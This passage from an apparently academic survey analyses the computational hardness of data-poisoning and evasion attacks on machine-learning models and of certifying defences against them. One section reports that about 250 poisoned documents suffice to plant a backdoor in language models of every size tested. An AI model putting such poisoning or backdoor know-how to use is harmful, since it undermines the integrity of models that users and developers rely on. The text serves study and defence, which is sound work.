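Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on linear models, giving the solver up to an hour per problem. In one test, they trained a support vector machine on 100 synthetic examples, with two features expanded to nine. The solver proved an attack optimal only when fewer than six labels could be flipped. For larger budgets, it still returned an attack and a valid upper bound on the possible damage, but the attack did less damage than the bound allowed.

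The solver succeeds at small budgets partly because it retrains quickly. It includes a search that swaps a few flipped labels for others and retrains the model on many candidates at once. For budgets up to about four flips, this search can try every possibility. There are 3.9 million ways to flip exactly four of 100 labels, but 1.2 billion ways to flip six.

The limit of five flips does not hold in general. For a linear regression on 320 medical records, Sosnin and colleagues report an optimal attack that alters 50 labels by up to 0.5 each and makes the training loss oscillate. Regression with squared error needs no switches for the loss because it does not use hinge loss.

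In these experiments, faster certification methods, which bound the weights one training step at a time, could not guarantee a test accuracy above 0% in any setting. The previous section's exact label-poisoning certificates for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using the connections between them, avoid this step-by-step calculation. However, they assume an infinitely wide network, so they do not measure how far an attack on a real network falls short of the optimum.

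### Bounds on the fewest label flips

When an exact answer is too hard to compute, lower and upper bounds can still give a range that contains it. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* computes both bounds for the label-flipping problem, in which the attacker wants one target input to get a chosen label.

For the upper bound, the method adds m + 1 copies of the target, all with the attacker's label, to the m original training examples and trains a linear classifier on the result. The copies outnumber the original examples, so the classifier is very likely to give the target the attacker's label. The method then flips every original label that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier fits the resulting data set perfectly, and the number of flips is the upper bound. The method trains ten such classifiers and keeps the lowest count.

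The method computes the lower bound by splitting the training set into parts, finding the fewest flips each part needs with an exact solver, and adding up the results. The sum can't exceed the true minimum, because a classifier that works for the whole set also works for each part. But the sum doesn't account for conflicts between examples in different parts. In the repaired triangle example from the third section, the attacker needs two flips. If the point examples and line examples go into separate parts, neither part needs any flips, so the lower bound is zero.

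Small parts make this worse. A linear classifier can usually fit any labels on a part with fewer examples than features, so such a part adds nothing to the sum.

The paper applies both methods to 15 data sets. Six of them show how wide the gap is:

| Data set | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.16 |
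| Clothing photographs, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,389.91 |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111.21 | 3,548.16 |
| Census incomes | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 |
| Emo (short texts), with features from the language model BERT | 11,678 | 560.45 | 2,153.26 |

The average upper bound is 3.8 times the average lower bound for Emo and at least 29 times for every other data set. For four of the 15 data sets, the average lower bound rounds to 0.00. The bounds also vary widely between targets. For the census data, the lower bound is zero for most targets but above 500 for 5%. In the digit data, the method found one image of a 0 that an attacker could cause to be classified as a 4 by flipping only two training labels.

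Comparison with an earlier method, IP-Relabel, suggests that some of the upper bounds are well above what a real attack needs. IP-Relabel estimates how much each training label influences the trained model and flips the most influential ones. On a set of film reviews with word-count features, it used 67 flips on average, while the average upper bound was 1,758. The retrained model gave targets the attacker's label 61% of the time with IP-Relabel's flips and 99% with the larger set of flips.

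However, the two numbers measure different things, because the upper bound also counts any flips needed just to make a linear classifier fit the data. IP-Relabel only has to change the prediction, but the attacker must know the victim's model and loss function. The method also often fails, and it found an attack for every target on only two of the 15 data sets.

### Inserting points one at a time

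For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Vartanian and colleagues give a greedy heuristic attack with a guarantee. At each step, the attack inserts the point that captures the most remaining targets, until the budget runs out.

Suppose the classifier uses one neighbour and the best attack with three insertions captures 27 targets. At least one of its three points must capture nine or more, so the first greedy insertion captures at least nine. If it captures only nine, at least 18 of the 27 are left, and one of the three points must capture at least six of them, so the second greedy insertion gains at least six. If it gains only six, the third gains at least four by the same reasoning. The greedy attack therefore captures at least 19 targets, or 70% of the optimum. As the budget grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

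With k neighbours, the attacker may need to insert up to ⌈k/2⌉ copies of a point to change one label, and the guarantee is divided by that number. For k = 5, the guarantee is about 21%.

The guarantee assumes every step finds the best single insertion, and finding it is itself NP-hard. Vartanian and colleagues search for groups of targets that one point can capture, starting with pairs and adding one target at a time. A group can work only if every smaller group within it does, which rules out many candidates early. The search can stop at any time and return the best point so far. If every step gets at least half of the best possible gain, the guarantee for one neighbour drops from 63% to 39%.

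In experiments by Vartanian and colleagues, the attacker had one minute per insertion and 50 targets. With 10,000 MNIST images or 6,000 motion-sensor recordings as training data, ten insertions changed the labels of more than half of the targets on average. They did not compute the optimum here, but no attack can change the labels of more than 50 targets, so on average the greedy attack achieved at least half of what an optimal attack could.

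### Gradients through the training run

An attacker can also use gradients for poisoning, by moving a poisoned example in the direction that most increases the trained model's error. This gradient has to account for how moving the example changes the trained model. Calculating it from the conditions that hold at a minimum of the training loss takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters.

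In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced back-gradient optimisation, an approximation that takes less computation. It stops training after a limited number of steps and then works backwards through them to find how each feature of the poisoned example affected the result. According to *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), this made it possible to attack small deep networks efficiently. The attacker still has to repeat the training as the poisoned example changes.

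Cinà and colleagues then asked whether attacks on linear classifiers need to solve the bilevel program. Their heuristic picks one class, places poisoned examples where that class's data are densest, and gives them another label. It uses a separate sample of data instead of the training set and never retrains the victim's model.

They tested the heuristic on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 300 or 400 clean training images and enough poisoned examples to make up 20% of the final training set. It raised the error about as much as earlier gradient attacks on the bilevel program, and sometimes more. For a logistic regression that separates frogs from ships, the heuristic produced 75 poisoned examples in 9 seconds, while the bilevel attack took 16,851 seconds (4.7 hours). The difference was smaller for a support vector machine that separates the digits 4 and 0, where the heuristic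 took 11 seconds and the bilevel attack took 123.

This doesn't show that the heuristic is close to optimal, because the bilevel attacks are heuristics too. They follow gradients on a nonconvex problem, and two heuristics can perform equally well and both be far from optimal. In a two-dimensional example, Cinà and colleagues show that the most damaging position for a poisoned point is far from the one their method chooses.

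### Large differences between targets

Poisoning experiments on neural networks usually report the average success rate over randomly chosen targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that this average hides how much success varies between targets. They used gradient matching, a clean-label attack that alters training images so that their gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model the wrong label for the target. The attacker computes both gradients on an already trained model, which avoids a full training run for every small change to the images.

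In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to make a network misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes as each of the nine other classes. The attacker could alter 1% of the training set, or 500 of 50,000 images. They trained the network from eight random starts for each of the 900 combinations of image and label. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded in all eight runs for 528 combinations and in less than 40% of runs for 157.

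Images that the network classifies reliably are harder to poison. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks for 40 passes through clean data and scored each test image by how often it was labeled correctly during training. For images with high scores, the attack's success rate fell to 47% for some of the attacker's labels, compared with 94% for images with low scores.

A low success rate could mean that no attack with 500 altered images works reliably, or only that gradient matching fails to find one. To predict difficulty without running an attack, Xu and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the budget. They take one gradient step from the clean model, just large enough to give the target the wrong label, and bound the share of poisoned data needed to make training settle at the resulting parameters. The bound helps to rank targets, but the optimal attack could need less poisoned data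 if it reached other parameters that give the target the same wrong label.

### Language models

In the largest poisoning experiments, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with more data for larger models. About 250 documents were enough at every size, so the poisoned share of the data was far smaller for the largest models. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

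Before this, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, so a training set 40 times larger would require 40 times as many poisoned documents. The experiments suggest that the budget for a backdoor attack should be measured as a number of documents rather than as a percentage, at least for models in this range and for the fairly simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested.

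Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 poisoned documents is an upper bound on the smallest number an attack needs. Their documents followed a fixed recipe, and they did not search for the most effective text, so a better attack might need 200 documents or only 20. Nobody knows the optimal poisoning attack on a large language model, and there is no useful lower bound to compare with working attacks.

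Exact methods are far from being usable on large language models. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations, so checking a single poisoned data set by training on it would take about 235 days on the hardware assumed in the first section. An exact solver would have to account for every possible poisoned data set, and the current one fails to finish within an hour with six flipped labels among 100 examples.

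Exact distances are also unknown for evasion on large models, so the figures of 2% to 5% may not hold there. An evasion attacker can still try many heuristics on the same model and keep the best result, as Marro and Lombardi did with seven. But comparing seven poisoning attacks on the 13-billion-parameter model would take seven training runs, or about four and a half years on the same hardware.

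## Polynomial-time attacks on randomly drawn data, and a task where hardness protects

The NP-hardness proofs for poisoning use training sets that encode a hard problem. Ordinary training data are closer to random draws from a large population, and a fast attack on such draws works against any learner that sometimes fails without an attack. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody consider a bad outcome that clean training already produces with a constant probability, such as 10%. It can be any outcome that a computer can check quickly, such as a wrong label for one particular input. They prove that a polynomial-time attacker can make this outcome nearly certain by replacing a number of training examples proportional to √m, where m is the size of the training set. Every replacement is a genuine example with its correct label.

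The attack is compatible with the NP-hardness results because it makes about √m changes, even when three would be enough. The matching result for evasion requires the input's coordinates to be independent, which is true of separately drawn training examples but not of the pixels in a photograph. By this measure, limits on the attacker's computing power protect less against poisoning than against evasion. The worst-case results for linear classifiers suggest the opposite, since evasion takes one division and optimal label flipping is NP-hard.

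### Training sets as coin flips

Suppose that half of all emails are spam, and that a crude learner ignores the text and always predicts whichever label is more common among its 10,000 training emails. The number of spam emails in the training set is distributed like the number of heads in 10,000 fair coin flips, with a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. An attacker who wants the learner to predict "spam" gets that result about 50% of the time without tampering with the data.

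Replacing 100 legitimate emails with spam emails raises the spam count by two standard deviations. The learner then predicts "spam" unless the original count was 4,900 or lower, so the probability of that prediction rises to about 98%. All the labels in the poisoned set are correct. An attacker who can see the whole training set and stops as soon as spam has a majority needs about 20 replacements on average, because half the time it needs none.

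With a million training emails, the standard deviation is 500 and the same attack takes 1,000 replacements. That is ten times as many, but 0.1% of the training set instead of 1%.

This is an example of concentration of measure. If an object has n independent random parts, then for any set of outcomes with constant probability, almost every outcome differs from some member of the set in only about √n parts. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) used this to show that, for any deterministic learner (one that always returns the same model for the same data), almost every clean training set has a damaging poisoned set near it. It did not give a fast way to find these poisoned sets.

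Finding a helpful change to the spam learner's data is easy because each extra spam email helps. A neural network has no such count to raise, and random changes work poorly. In the spam example, swapping 100 randomly chosen emails for emails of the opposite kind typically moves the count by about 10 in either direction, and the chance of raising it by at least 50 is about 3 in ten million.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, prove that two natural strategies need exponentially many tests in general. One is to choose every training set to test before seeing any results. The other is to test only training sets that differ from the original by no more than the attack's budget. A fast attack therefore has to test some training sets outside the budget, even though the one it finally produces must be within it.

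### An attack that works on any learner

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack goes through the training examples in order and keeps track of a running chance. This is the probability of the bad outcome if the examples so far stay as they are and the rest are fresh random draws. To estimate it, the attacker completes the training set at random many times, trains a model on each completed set and counts the bad outcomes. It then deals with the next example as follows:

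1. Look for a replacement that would raise the running chance by at least a threshold τ. If there is one, use it, whatever the original example was.
2. If there is none, look at the original example. If keeping it would lower the running chance by τ or more, replace it with the best example found.
3. Otherwise, keep the original.

The running chance starts at μ, such as 10%, and must end at 0 or 1, because the complete training set determines the outcome. When the attacker keeps an example, the running chance moves by less than τ, and these moves have no downward trend. Over m examples, they typically add up to around τ√m, as in a random walk. If τ is a small fraction of μ/√m, the moves are very unlikely to bring the running chance down to 0, so it almost always ends at 1.

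Similarly, the attacker makes at most about 1/τ replacements, because each one adds at least τ on average and the total rise cannot exceed 1.

In the spam example, fixing the first email as spam raises the running chance by about 0.4 percentage points. The proof sets the threshold τ at about 0.12 points to reach a final probability of 98%. The attacker makes roughly the first 150 emails spam, which takes about 75 replacements because half of them already are. By then the running chance is about 94%, and one more spam email would add less than τ, so the attacker leaves the following emails alone until a single email can again change the chance by 0.12 points.

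For a final probability ρ, the average number of replacements is at most (2/μ)·√(m·ln(2/(1 − ρ))). With μ = 0.5, ρ = 0.98 and m = 10,000, this bound is about 858. The spam learner needs far fewer replacements, but the bound has to hold for every deterministic polynomial-time learner.

The attacker only has to run the learner, draw examples from the population and look up their correct labels, without understanding how the learner works. It decides about each example without seeing the later ones, so it can work while the data are still coming in.

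### Smaller starting chances

If the learner fails on only 1% of clean training sets, the formula gives about 42,900 replacements for a training set of 10,000, which is useless because it exceeds the size of the set. A running chance of 1% can reach zero in a few small downward steps, so the threshold τ has to be tiny, which allows a huge number of replacements.

Etesami and colleagues fix this by measuring changes as ratios. Their attacker replaces an example if doing so would multiply the running chance by at least e^λ, or if keeping the original would divide it by at least e^λ, where λ is a small positive number. A running chance above zero therefore cannot drop to zero in one step.

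We can count the replacements by following the logarithm of the running chance. It starts at ln ε, where ε is the starting chance, and ends at ln 1 = 0, a total rise of ln(1/ε). Each replacement contributes at least λ on average. Each of the m steps can also lose up to λ²/2 on average, because the logarithm of a randomly varying quantity averages slightly less than the logarithm of its mean. If T is the average number of replacements, then

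λT − mλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε)

The best choice is λ = √(2 ln(1/ε)/m), which gives T ≤ √(2m·ln(1/ε)). For 10,000 training examples, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Starting chance | Average replacements to reach 98%, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody | Average replacements with exact running chances, Etesami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 858 | 118 |
| 10% | 4,292 | 215 |
| 1% | more than the whole training set | 303 |

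The last column is for an attacker who knows every running chance exactly and so always succeeds. A real attacker estimates them from samples and cannot measure very small ones, so the polynomial-time version stops if the running chance falls too low. Etesami and colleagues prove that this rarely happens. Their final attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ and makes at most a constant times √(m·ln(1/(εδ))) replacements. Apart from the constant, no attack can improve on this for every learner, even with unlimited computing time.

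### Why evasion needs independent coordinates

The same method gives an evasion attack when applied to the coordinates of a random test input instead of the training examples. The fixed classifier must already mislabel some fraction of inputs. The attacker changes a correctly classified input into a nearby one that the classifier mislabels, meaning that its output differs from the true label of the changed input. The definition in the first section instead compares the classifier's labels before and after the change. The budget limits how many coordinates the attacker can change, but not by how much.

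If the 3,072 values of a small colour image were independent and the classifier mislabelled 1% of images, the attacker would change about 168 values (5.5%) on average. But the values in a photograph are not independent, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. If the attacker keeps the top third of a photograph and draws the remaining pixels independently, the result is mostly noise, and the classifier's error rate on noise does not reliably predict its error rate on photographs.

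The attacker could instead complete the picture realistically, and Etesami and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for parts that depend on one another. In that version, however, each change affects how all the later parts are drawn, so changing a patch of sky near the top to a patch of wall could turn a beach into a kitchen. The classifier gets the resulting picture wrong, but the picture is not a slightly altered copy of the original.

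Independent training examples don't have this problem. Replacing the 50th email doesn't change what the 51st would have been, so the poisoned set differs from the clean one only at the replacements. The contents of a single example can be arbitrarily complex, since only the draws have to be independent. Real collections may violate even this condition, for instance when web pages copy text from one another.

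Etesami and colleagues extend the evasion attack to inputs with independent, normally distributed coordinates under the L1 distance. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that the 2018 result does not cover the L-infinity distance, which is the usual one for images.

### Where the attack fails or takes too long

The attack needs a non-negligible chance of failure before any data is changed. If only 10% of emails are spam, a training set of 10,000 contains about 1,000 spam emails, and the chance that spam forms a majority is below 10⁻²²⁰⁰. To make spam the majority, the attacker has to replace about 4,000 emails, and the square-root bound is not useful in this case.

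A learner is more likely to fail on inputs that few training examples bear on. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies a learner that trains on flips of many coins and has to predict one more flip of a target coin. With 10,000 flips of 100 fair coins, each coin has about 100 flips. If the learner predicts each coin from its own flips alone, the attacker can make all of its changes to the target coin's flips. Changing ten tails to heads, which alters 0.1% of the training set, gives heads a majority with a probability of about 97%.

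Backdoors are at the other extreme. A model trained on clean data has almost no chance of responding to a secret trigger in exactly the way an attacker wants, so the attacker has nothing to amplify. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with about 250 documents work instead because the model learns the trigger directly from the poisoned documents.

The attack also makes failures more frequent without making them worse. Suppose a learner's error rate exceeds 5% on one in ten clean training sets. The attacker can raise it to about 5% or more on nearly all training sets, but the theorem does not show how to raise it to 20%. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody therefore see no conflict with robust learning methods that keep the overall error small on poisoned data.

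Above all, the attacker has to train a very large number of models. Estimating a running chance near 50% to within half a percentage point takes about 10,000 training runs. Making one such estimate for each of 10,000 examples takes 10⁸ runs, and the real attack needs finer estimates and several candidate replacements per example. If a training run takes one second, 10⁸ runs take three years. For the language model in the first section, at 33 hours per run, they would take about 380,000 years. An evasion attacker only has to run the finished model, and 10⁸ runs at 2 milliseconds each take 56 hours.

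The proven upper bound on the running time is much higher still. In the 2018 proof, it grows with the twelfth power of m, which is 10⁴⁸ for 10,000 examples. Because this bound is polynomial, a defence cannot rely on the attack being intractable in theory. But nobody could carry out the attack in this form against a large model, so an attacker would have to use a heuristic instead.

### A task protected by signatures

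Computational hardness can protect a classifier from evasion attacks on at least some tasks. Garg and colleagues construct a task where adversarial examples exist for most inputs, but an attacker who could find them quickly could also break a standard form of cryptography.

Their construction uses digital signatures. A signer has a secret signing key and a matching public verification key, which anyone can use to quickly check whether a signature belongs to a message. Without the signing key, producing a valid signature for a new message should be infeasible, even for someone who has seen signatures on other messages. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Garg and colleagues need unusually short signatures, so they assume that inverting the function takes exponential time.

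They start from any task with a classifier h that is accurate but has adversarial examples, and change it as follows:

1. For each input x, generate a fresh pair of keys and sign x.
2. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key even if a fixed fraction of the bits are wrong.
3. Make the new input out of x, its signature and the encoded key. The label stays the same.
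4. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns h(x), and otherwise it reports tampering.

Suppose that changing 20 bits of x is enough to fool h, that signatures are 500 bits long, and that the code can correct up to 1,000 wrong bits. An attacker with unlimited time changes the 20 bits, tries possible signatures until one is valid for the altered x, and writes it over the old one. This takes at most 520 bit changes. A polynomial-time attacker has only a negligible chance of forging the new signature. It also cannot replace the key with its own by changing at most 1,000 bits, because the code would restore the original key. Unless it forges a signature, it can therefore succeed only on inputs that h already gets wrong.

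If the whole task used a single key pair, the learner would need the verification key in addition to its training examples, and only someone with the secret key could generate more data. Giving each input its own fresh keys solves both problems, but without the code, an attacker could swap the keys.

This is consistent with the polynomial-time evasion attack on independent coordinates, because the signature depends on x and so the coordinates of the new input are not independent. Changing one bit of x invalidates the signature.

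Some systems have to act on an input at once, so they can't respond by reporting tampering. For these cases Garg and colleagues give a second task, with labels 0 and 1. Inputs labelled 1 carry n copies of a valid signature, and inputs labelled 0 carry n copies of an invalid random string. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker has to damage all n copies, which exceeds the budget. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker only has to forge one signature. An attacker with unlimited computation can do this for every input labelled 0, raising the error rate from zero to one half, but a polynomial-time attacker almost never succeeds.

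### How artificial the task is

In the first task, h is as fragile as before, and all the protection comes from the signature check. Photographs of stop signs don't come with signatures certifying what the sign looked like before anyone touched it. A camera could sign its pictures to stop an attacker from altering the files later, but it would also sign a picture of a stop sign with stickers on it. In the second task, the label records whether the signature is valid, so the classifier only performs a cryptographic check.

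Garg and colleagues also show that, under cryptographic assumptions, some tasks require computational protection because no polynomial-time learner can find a classifier that resists unlimited attackers. They add signatures to such a task. Every efficient learner for the resulting task still produces a classifier that an unlimited attacker can defeat, but there is a classifier that resists polynomial-time attackers.

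They acknowledge that their tasks may look ad hoc, but say no one had previously proved that hardness could help robust learning. They also argue that a large input can be altered in exponentially many ways, so a wide gap between fast and unlimited attackers could occur on more natural tasks. They leave open whether it occurs for image classification. The evidence from small networks is not encouraging, since Marro and Lombardi's fast heuristics came within a few per cent of the exact distances.

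### From protection back to hardness

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a computer can efficiently generate a task's data and check distances, and that, for some learner, attackers with unlimited computation succeed noticeably more often than polynomial-time attackers. Then NP must contain problems that are hard on average. Specifically, it is possible to efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a satisfying assignment, but no efficient algorithm can find one with more than negligible probability.

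The proof uses a procedure that draws training data, trains a classifier h, draws a test input x with label y, and writes the statement "some x′ within the budget of x gets a label other than y" as a logical formula. The formula's satisfying assignments encode the adversarial examples. If unlimited attackers succeed on half the test inputs and fast attackers on almost none, then half of these formulas have a satisfying assignment, but a fast algorithm can almost never find one.

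The proof combines many formulas into larger ones that nearly always have a solution. Out of 1,000 of the original formulas, about 500 have a solution. A larger formula can require solutions to any 250 of the 1,000, so it almost certainly has a solution, but a fast algorithm has little chance of finding one. Combining many of these larger formulas makes that chance negligible.

A gap of this kind therefore requires more than P ≠ NP. Evasion is NP-complete for ReLU networks, but if every problem in NP were easy on average, fast attackers would still succeed about as often as computationally unlimited ones on any task whose data a computer can generate. Garg and colleagues ask whether such a gap would also imply that one-way functions exist, which is the assumption behind signatures, but they do not settle the question.

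### Could a poisoning problem be protected in the same way?

If the training examples are independent, the learner is fast and deterministic, and the attacker's desired outcome is easy to check, a polynomial-time attacker can succeed by replacing about √m of the m training examples, provided the outcome has a non-negligible chance of occurring with clean data. In this setting, cryptography could at best protect against poisoning by attackers who replace fewer examples, or against outcomes that almost never occur with clean data.

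Signing the training data shows how little the first option can help. In the original spam example, suppose that a trusted party signs every email together with its label, and that the learner discards duplicates and examples with invalid signatures. A polynomial-time attacker can no longer add spam emails of its own, but it can still damage the signatures of legitimate emails so that the learner discards them. Removing 200 legitimate emails shifts the balance between the two labels by 200, as does replacing 100 of them with spam. An attacker with unlimited computation could forge signatures and would need only the 100 replacements, so signing only doubles the number of emails that a polynomial-time attacker must alter.

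The gap can be much larger for an outcome that almost never occurs on clean data. Take the population in which only 10% of emails are spam, and add a rule to the learner: if any training email contains a valid signature for a built-in verification key, the learner predicts "spam" for everything. Ordinary emails contain no such signature. An unlimited attacker can forge one and needs only a single poisoned example, whereas a polynomial-time attacker has to replace about 4,000 emails. A poisoning equivalent of the tasks of Garg and colleagues is therefore possible in principle, but this learner is even more artificial than those tasks, and its designer could remove the weakness by deleting the rule.

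*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues, under several assumptions, that an attacker cannot use poisoning to plant a cryptographically protected backdoor. The model has to learn the rule for recognising the trigger from poisoned examples. If the rule is efficiently learnable, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it by rerunning the attacker's procedure. If it is not, no polynomial-time poisoning attack can install it reliably. A rule for recognising valid signatures is probably not efficiently learnable, since Garg and colleagues note that a classifier that checks signatures is hard to construct without the verification key.

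## The computational difficulty of defence

An attacker needs only one change that works, while a defender who wants a guarantee must rule out every change within the budget. Many defences therefore involve the same hard problems as the attacks, and some involve harder ones.

### Training a network to be robust

The first section's example of a second-level problem came from Marro and Lombardi. In this problem, a defender chooses a ReLU network's parameters so that every input within ε of x gets the same label. They prove that the problem is complete for the second level, whereas attacking the finished network is NP-complete. The defence takes place during training, but it protects against evasion, and the training data is not poisoned.

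The proof starts from the same problem as the one-neuron poisoning proof in the fourth section. Given a formula with two groups of variables, s and t, the problem is to decide whether some setting of s makes the formula false for every t. The s variables become parameters, which must be 0 or 1. The t variables become inputs, which start at ½ and can move anywhere between 0 and 1. The network labels an input "yes" if the formula is true and "no" if it is false, except that it always labels the starting point "no".

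An example is the formula (s or t) and (s or not t). If the defender sets s to 1, the formula is true whatever t is, so moving t from ½ to 1 changes the label from "no" to "yes". If the defender sets s to 0, the two clauses contradict each other, so every input gets "no" and the network is robust. Without the exception for the starting point, the network with s = 1 would output "yes" everywhere and would also count as robust.

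The theorem as printed contains an error. It requires parameters such that, *if* they are valid, every nearby input gets the same label. Any invalid setting, such as s = 0.5, satisfies this automatically, which would make the problem trivial. The proof in the appendix instead requires parameters that are valid *and* give every nearby input the same label, and the theorem holds under that condition.

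The limits on valid parameters are essential to the proof. A defender free to choose every weight could set the last layer to zero, so that the network gives every input the same label. This network would be perfectly robust but useless. In practice, training rules it out by requiring accuracy. The validity condition can also require accuracy, but the theorem doesn't show that robust training is still hard when that is the only restriction.

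Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences against evasion. They also list more ordinary reasons, namely that an attacker can query the model and concentrate on one input, while a defender has to protect most inputs without losing much accuracy. These reasons might be enough to explain this on their own, since the broken defences were not attempts to solve the worst-case instances in the proof.

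### Checking each input instead

A defender can also check for robustness when each input arrives. Marro and Lombardi's method, Counter-Attack, runs an exact evasion attack on every input and rejects the input if the model gives any point within ε of it a different label.

Suppose a classifier labels numbers above 5 as "+" and the rest as "−", and an attacker can move an input by at most ε = 1. Moving an input from 4.5 to 5.5 changes its label, but Counter-Attack rejects 5.5 because 4.5 is within 1 of it and has a different label. This works for any classifier because distance is the same in both directions, so if x′ is an adversarial example for x, then x is one for x′.

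An attacker with a larger budget can still succeed, in this case by moving the input past 6. For a ReLU network, the attacker has to find an input that the network mislabels and whose neighbours within ε all get the same wrong label. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, while running the defence only requires solving an NP-hard problem. The defender now has the easier task, although Marro and Lombardi expect such attacks to be easy in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

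A defence can make attacks hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy only if the defence is itself slow, assuming that this level is strictly harder than NP. If the classifier and its defence together run in polynomial time, a computer can check any proposed adversarial example quickly, so attacking them is in NP. Counter-Attack is slow because it runs an exact solver on every input, which is feasible only for small networks.

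Counter-Attack rejects genuine inputs near the boundary, such as an unaltered 4.5, and these must then be handled another way, perhaps by a slower model or a human reviewer. If a network is fragile everywhere, it rejects every input. Its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who only wants an input rejected.

Replacing the exact solver with heuristic attacks makes the check much faster. Every rejection is still justified, but the check can miss adversarial examples. On Marro and Lombardi's small networks, a linear formula predicted the exact distance from the heuristic distance with an average R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10 (1 would be perfect). A defender could use such a formula to correct the heuristic distances. But these figures come from ordinary test images, and an attacker could look for inputs on which the heuristics do badly.

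### Certifying a training set

A certificate against poisoning guarantees that no data set D′ within budget b of D makes the trained model meet the attacker's goal G. Certification is therefore the complement of the attack problem, so if deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard, deciding whether a certificate exists is coNP-hard. If the attack problem is also in NP, exact certification is coNP-complete.

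The triangle from the third section illustrates this for label flips. Certifying that one flip cannot change the target's label means proving that no single point touches all three lines. This is easy for a triangle, but nobody knows a fast method that always works for large networks of points. For the one-neuron learner in the fourth section, poisoning is complete for the second level, so certification is as hard as the complement of any second-level problem.

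In practice the defender receives the poisoned set D′ and doesn't know the clean set D. For flipped labels and altered examples, the symmetry behind Counter-Attack solves this problem. If D′ is within b changes of D, then D is within b changes of D′, so the defender can certify D′ and conclude that D would have given the same prediction.

Insertions are different, because undoing an insertion is a deletion. Suppose an attacker may have added up to b records to the land survey from the third section, and an auditor wants to rule out that the genuine records alone would have given heights of 1, 2 and 3 metres for A, B and C. The auditor has to show that no deletion of up to b records gives these heights, which is coNP-hard in general. The attack on this learner is easy, however, because one unrestricted insertion can set all the heights.

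Certification can be computationally easy even when the classifier is not robust. For a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier and a single target, certification against insertions requires no computation, because a single insertion always succeeds and so no certificate exists.

A fast certifier can avoid the hardness if it is allowed to miss some safe data sets, though every data set it certifies must be safe. The lower bounds on label flips in the fifth section work this way, as do certificates from voting among sub-classifiers. Unless P = NP, every fast certifier of this kind for a coNP-hard problem must miss some safe data sets.

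### Learners that certify each prediction

Certificates of this kind guarantee that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) studies learners that guarantee a correct label if the attacker inserted at most b examples and the true classification rule is simple enough by some chosen measure. Without the simplicity condition, a flexible learner could never guarantee a label, since it can fit the training data with either label for the new input.

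One measure of simplicity is the distance from the new input to the boundary, meaning the nearest point that the true rule labels differently. Suppose that the closest "+" examples are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the input, the closest "−" examples are at 2.5, 6 and 8, and at most one example is false (b = 1). If the input's true label is "+", only one of the "−" examples can be false, so the boundary can be at most 6 away. If its true label is "−", the boundary can be at most 2 away. The learner therefore answers "+", which is guaranteed to be correct if the boundary is more than 2 away. The calculation only requires sorting distances, and it works for any number of labels.

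The problem changes if the boundary must be at least r from every genuine training example as well as from the new input. Genuine examples with different labels must then be at least 2r apart, so if two training examples with different labels are closer than that, at least one is false. If we connect every such pair with an edge in a graph, the smallest possible number of false examples is the size of the graph's smallest vertex cover.

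With two labels, every line joins a "+" to a "−". The smallest vertex cover is then the same size as the largest set of lines that share no endpoints, and a computer can find that set quickly. Blum and Saless use this to build an efficient learner.

With three or more labels, the problem is NP-hard. Three examples with different labels can form a triangle of close pairs, which is impossible with two labels because two of the examples would share a label. For the general proof, Blum and Saless start from a network in which every point has k lines, where k is at least three. They give its points k labels so that no line joins two points with the same label, then place the points in space so that exactly the joined pairs are closer than 2r.

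Even when the optimisation is manageable, the learner may have to repeat it for every new input, which roughly amounts to retraining the model each time. Blum and Saless avoid this for data with one feature, measuring simplicity by how often the true label changes along the line. Their learner prepares tables in advance, so each prediction then takes a number of steps proportional to b. In their example, the learner guarantees a "+" if there are no false examples and the true label changes fewer than nine times. With up to four false examples, the guarantee requires fewer than three changes, and with up to six, the learner abstains.

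### How much poison a learner can tolerate

Some limits on learning from poisoned data apply even with unlimited computation. In the malicious noise model, which Blum and Saless trace to Valiant (1985) and Kearns and Li (1993), an attacker replaces each training example with probability η and can choose any new input and label. Kearns and Li established one such limit for this model, which follows from a short argument.

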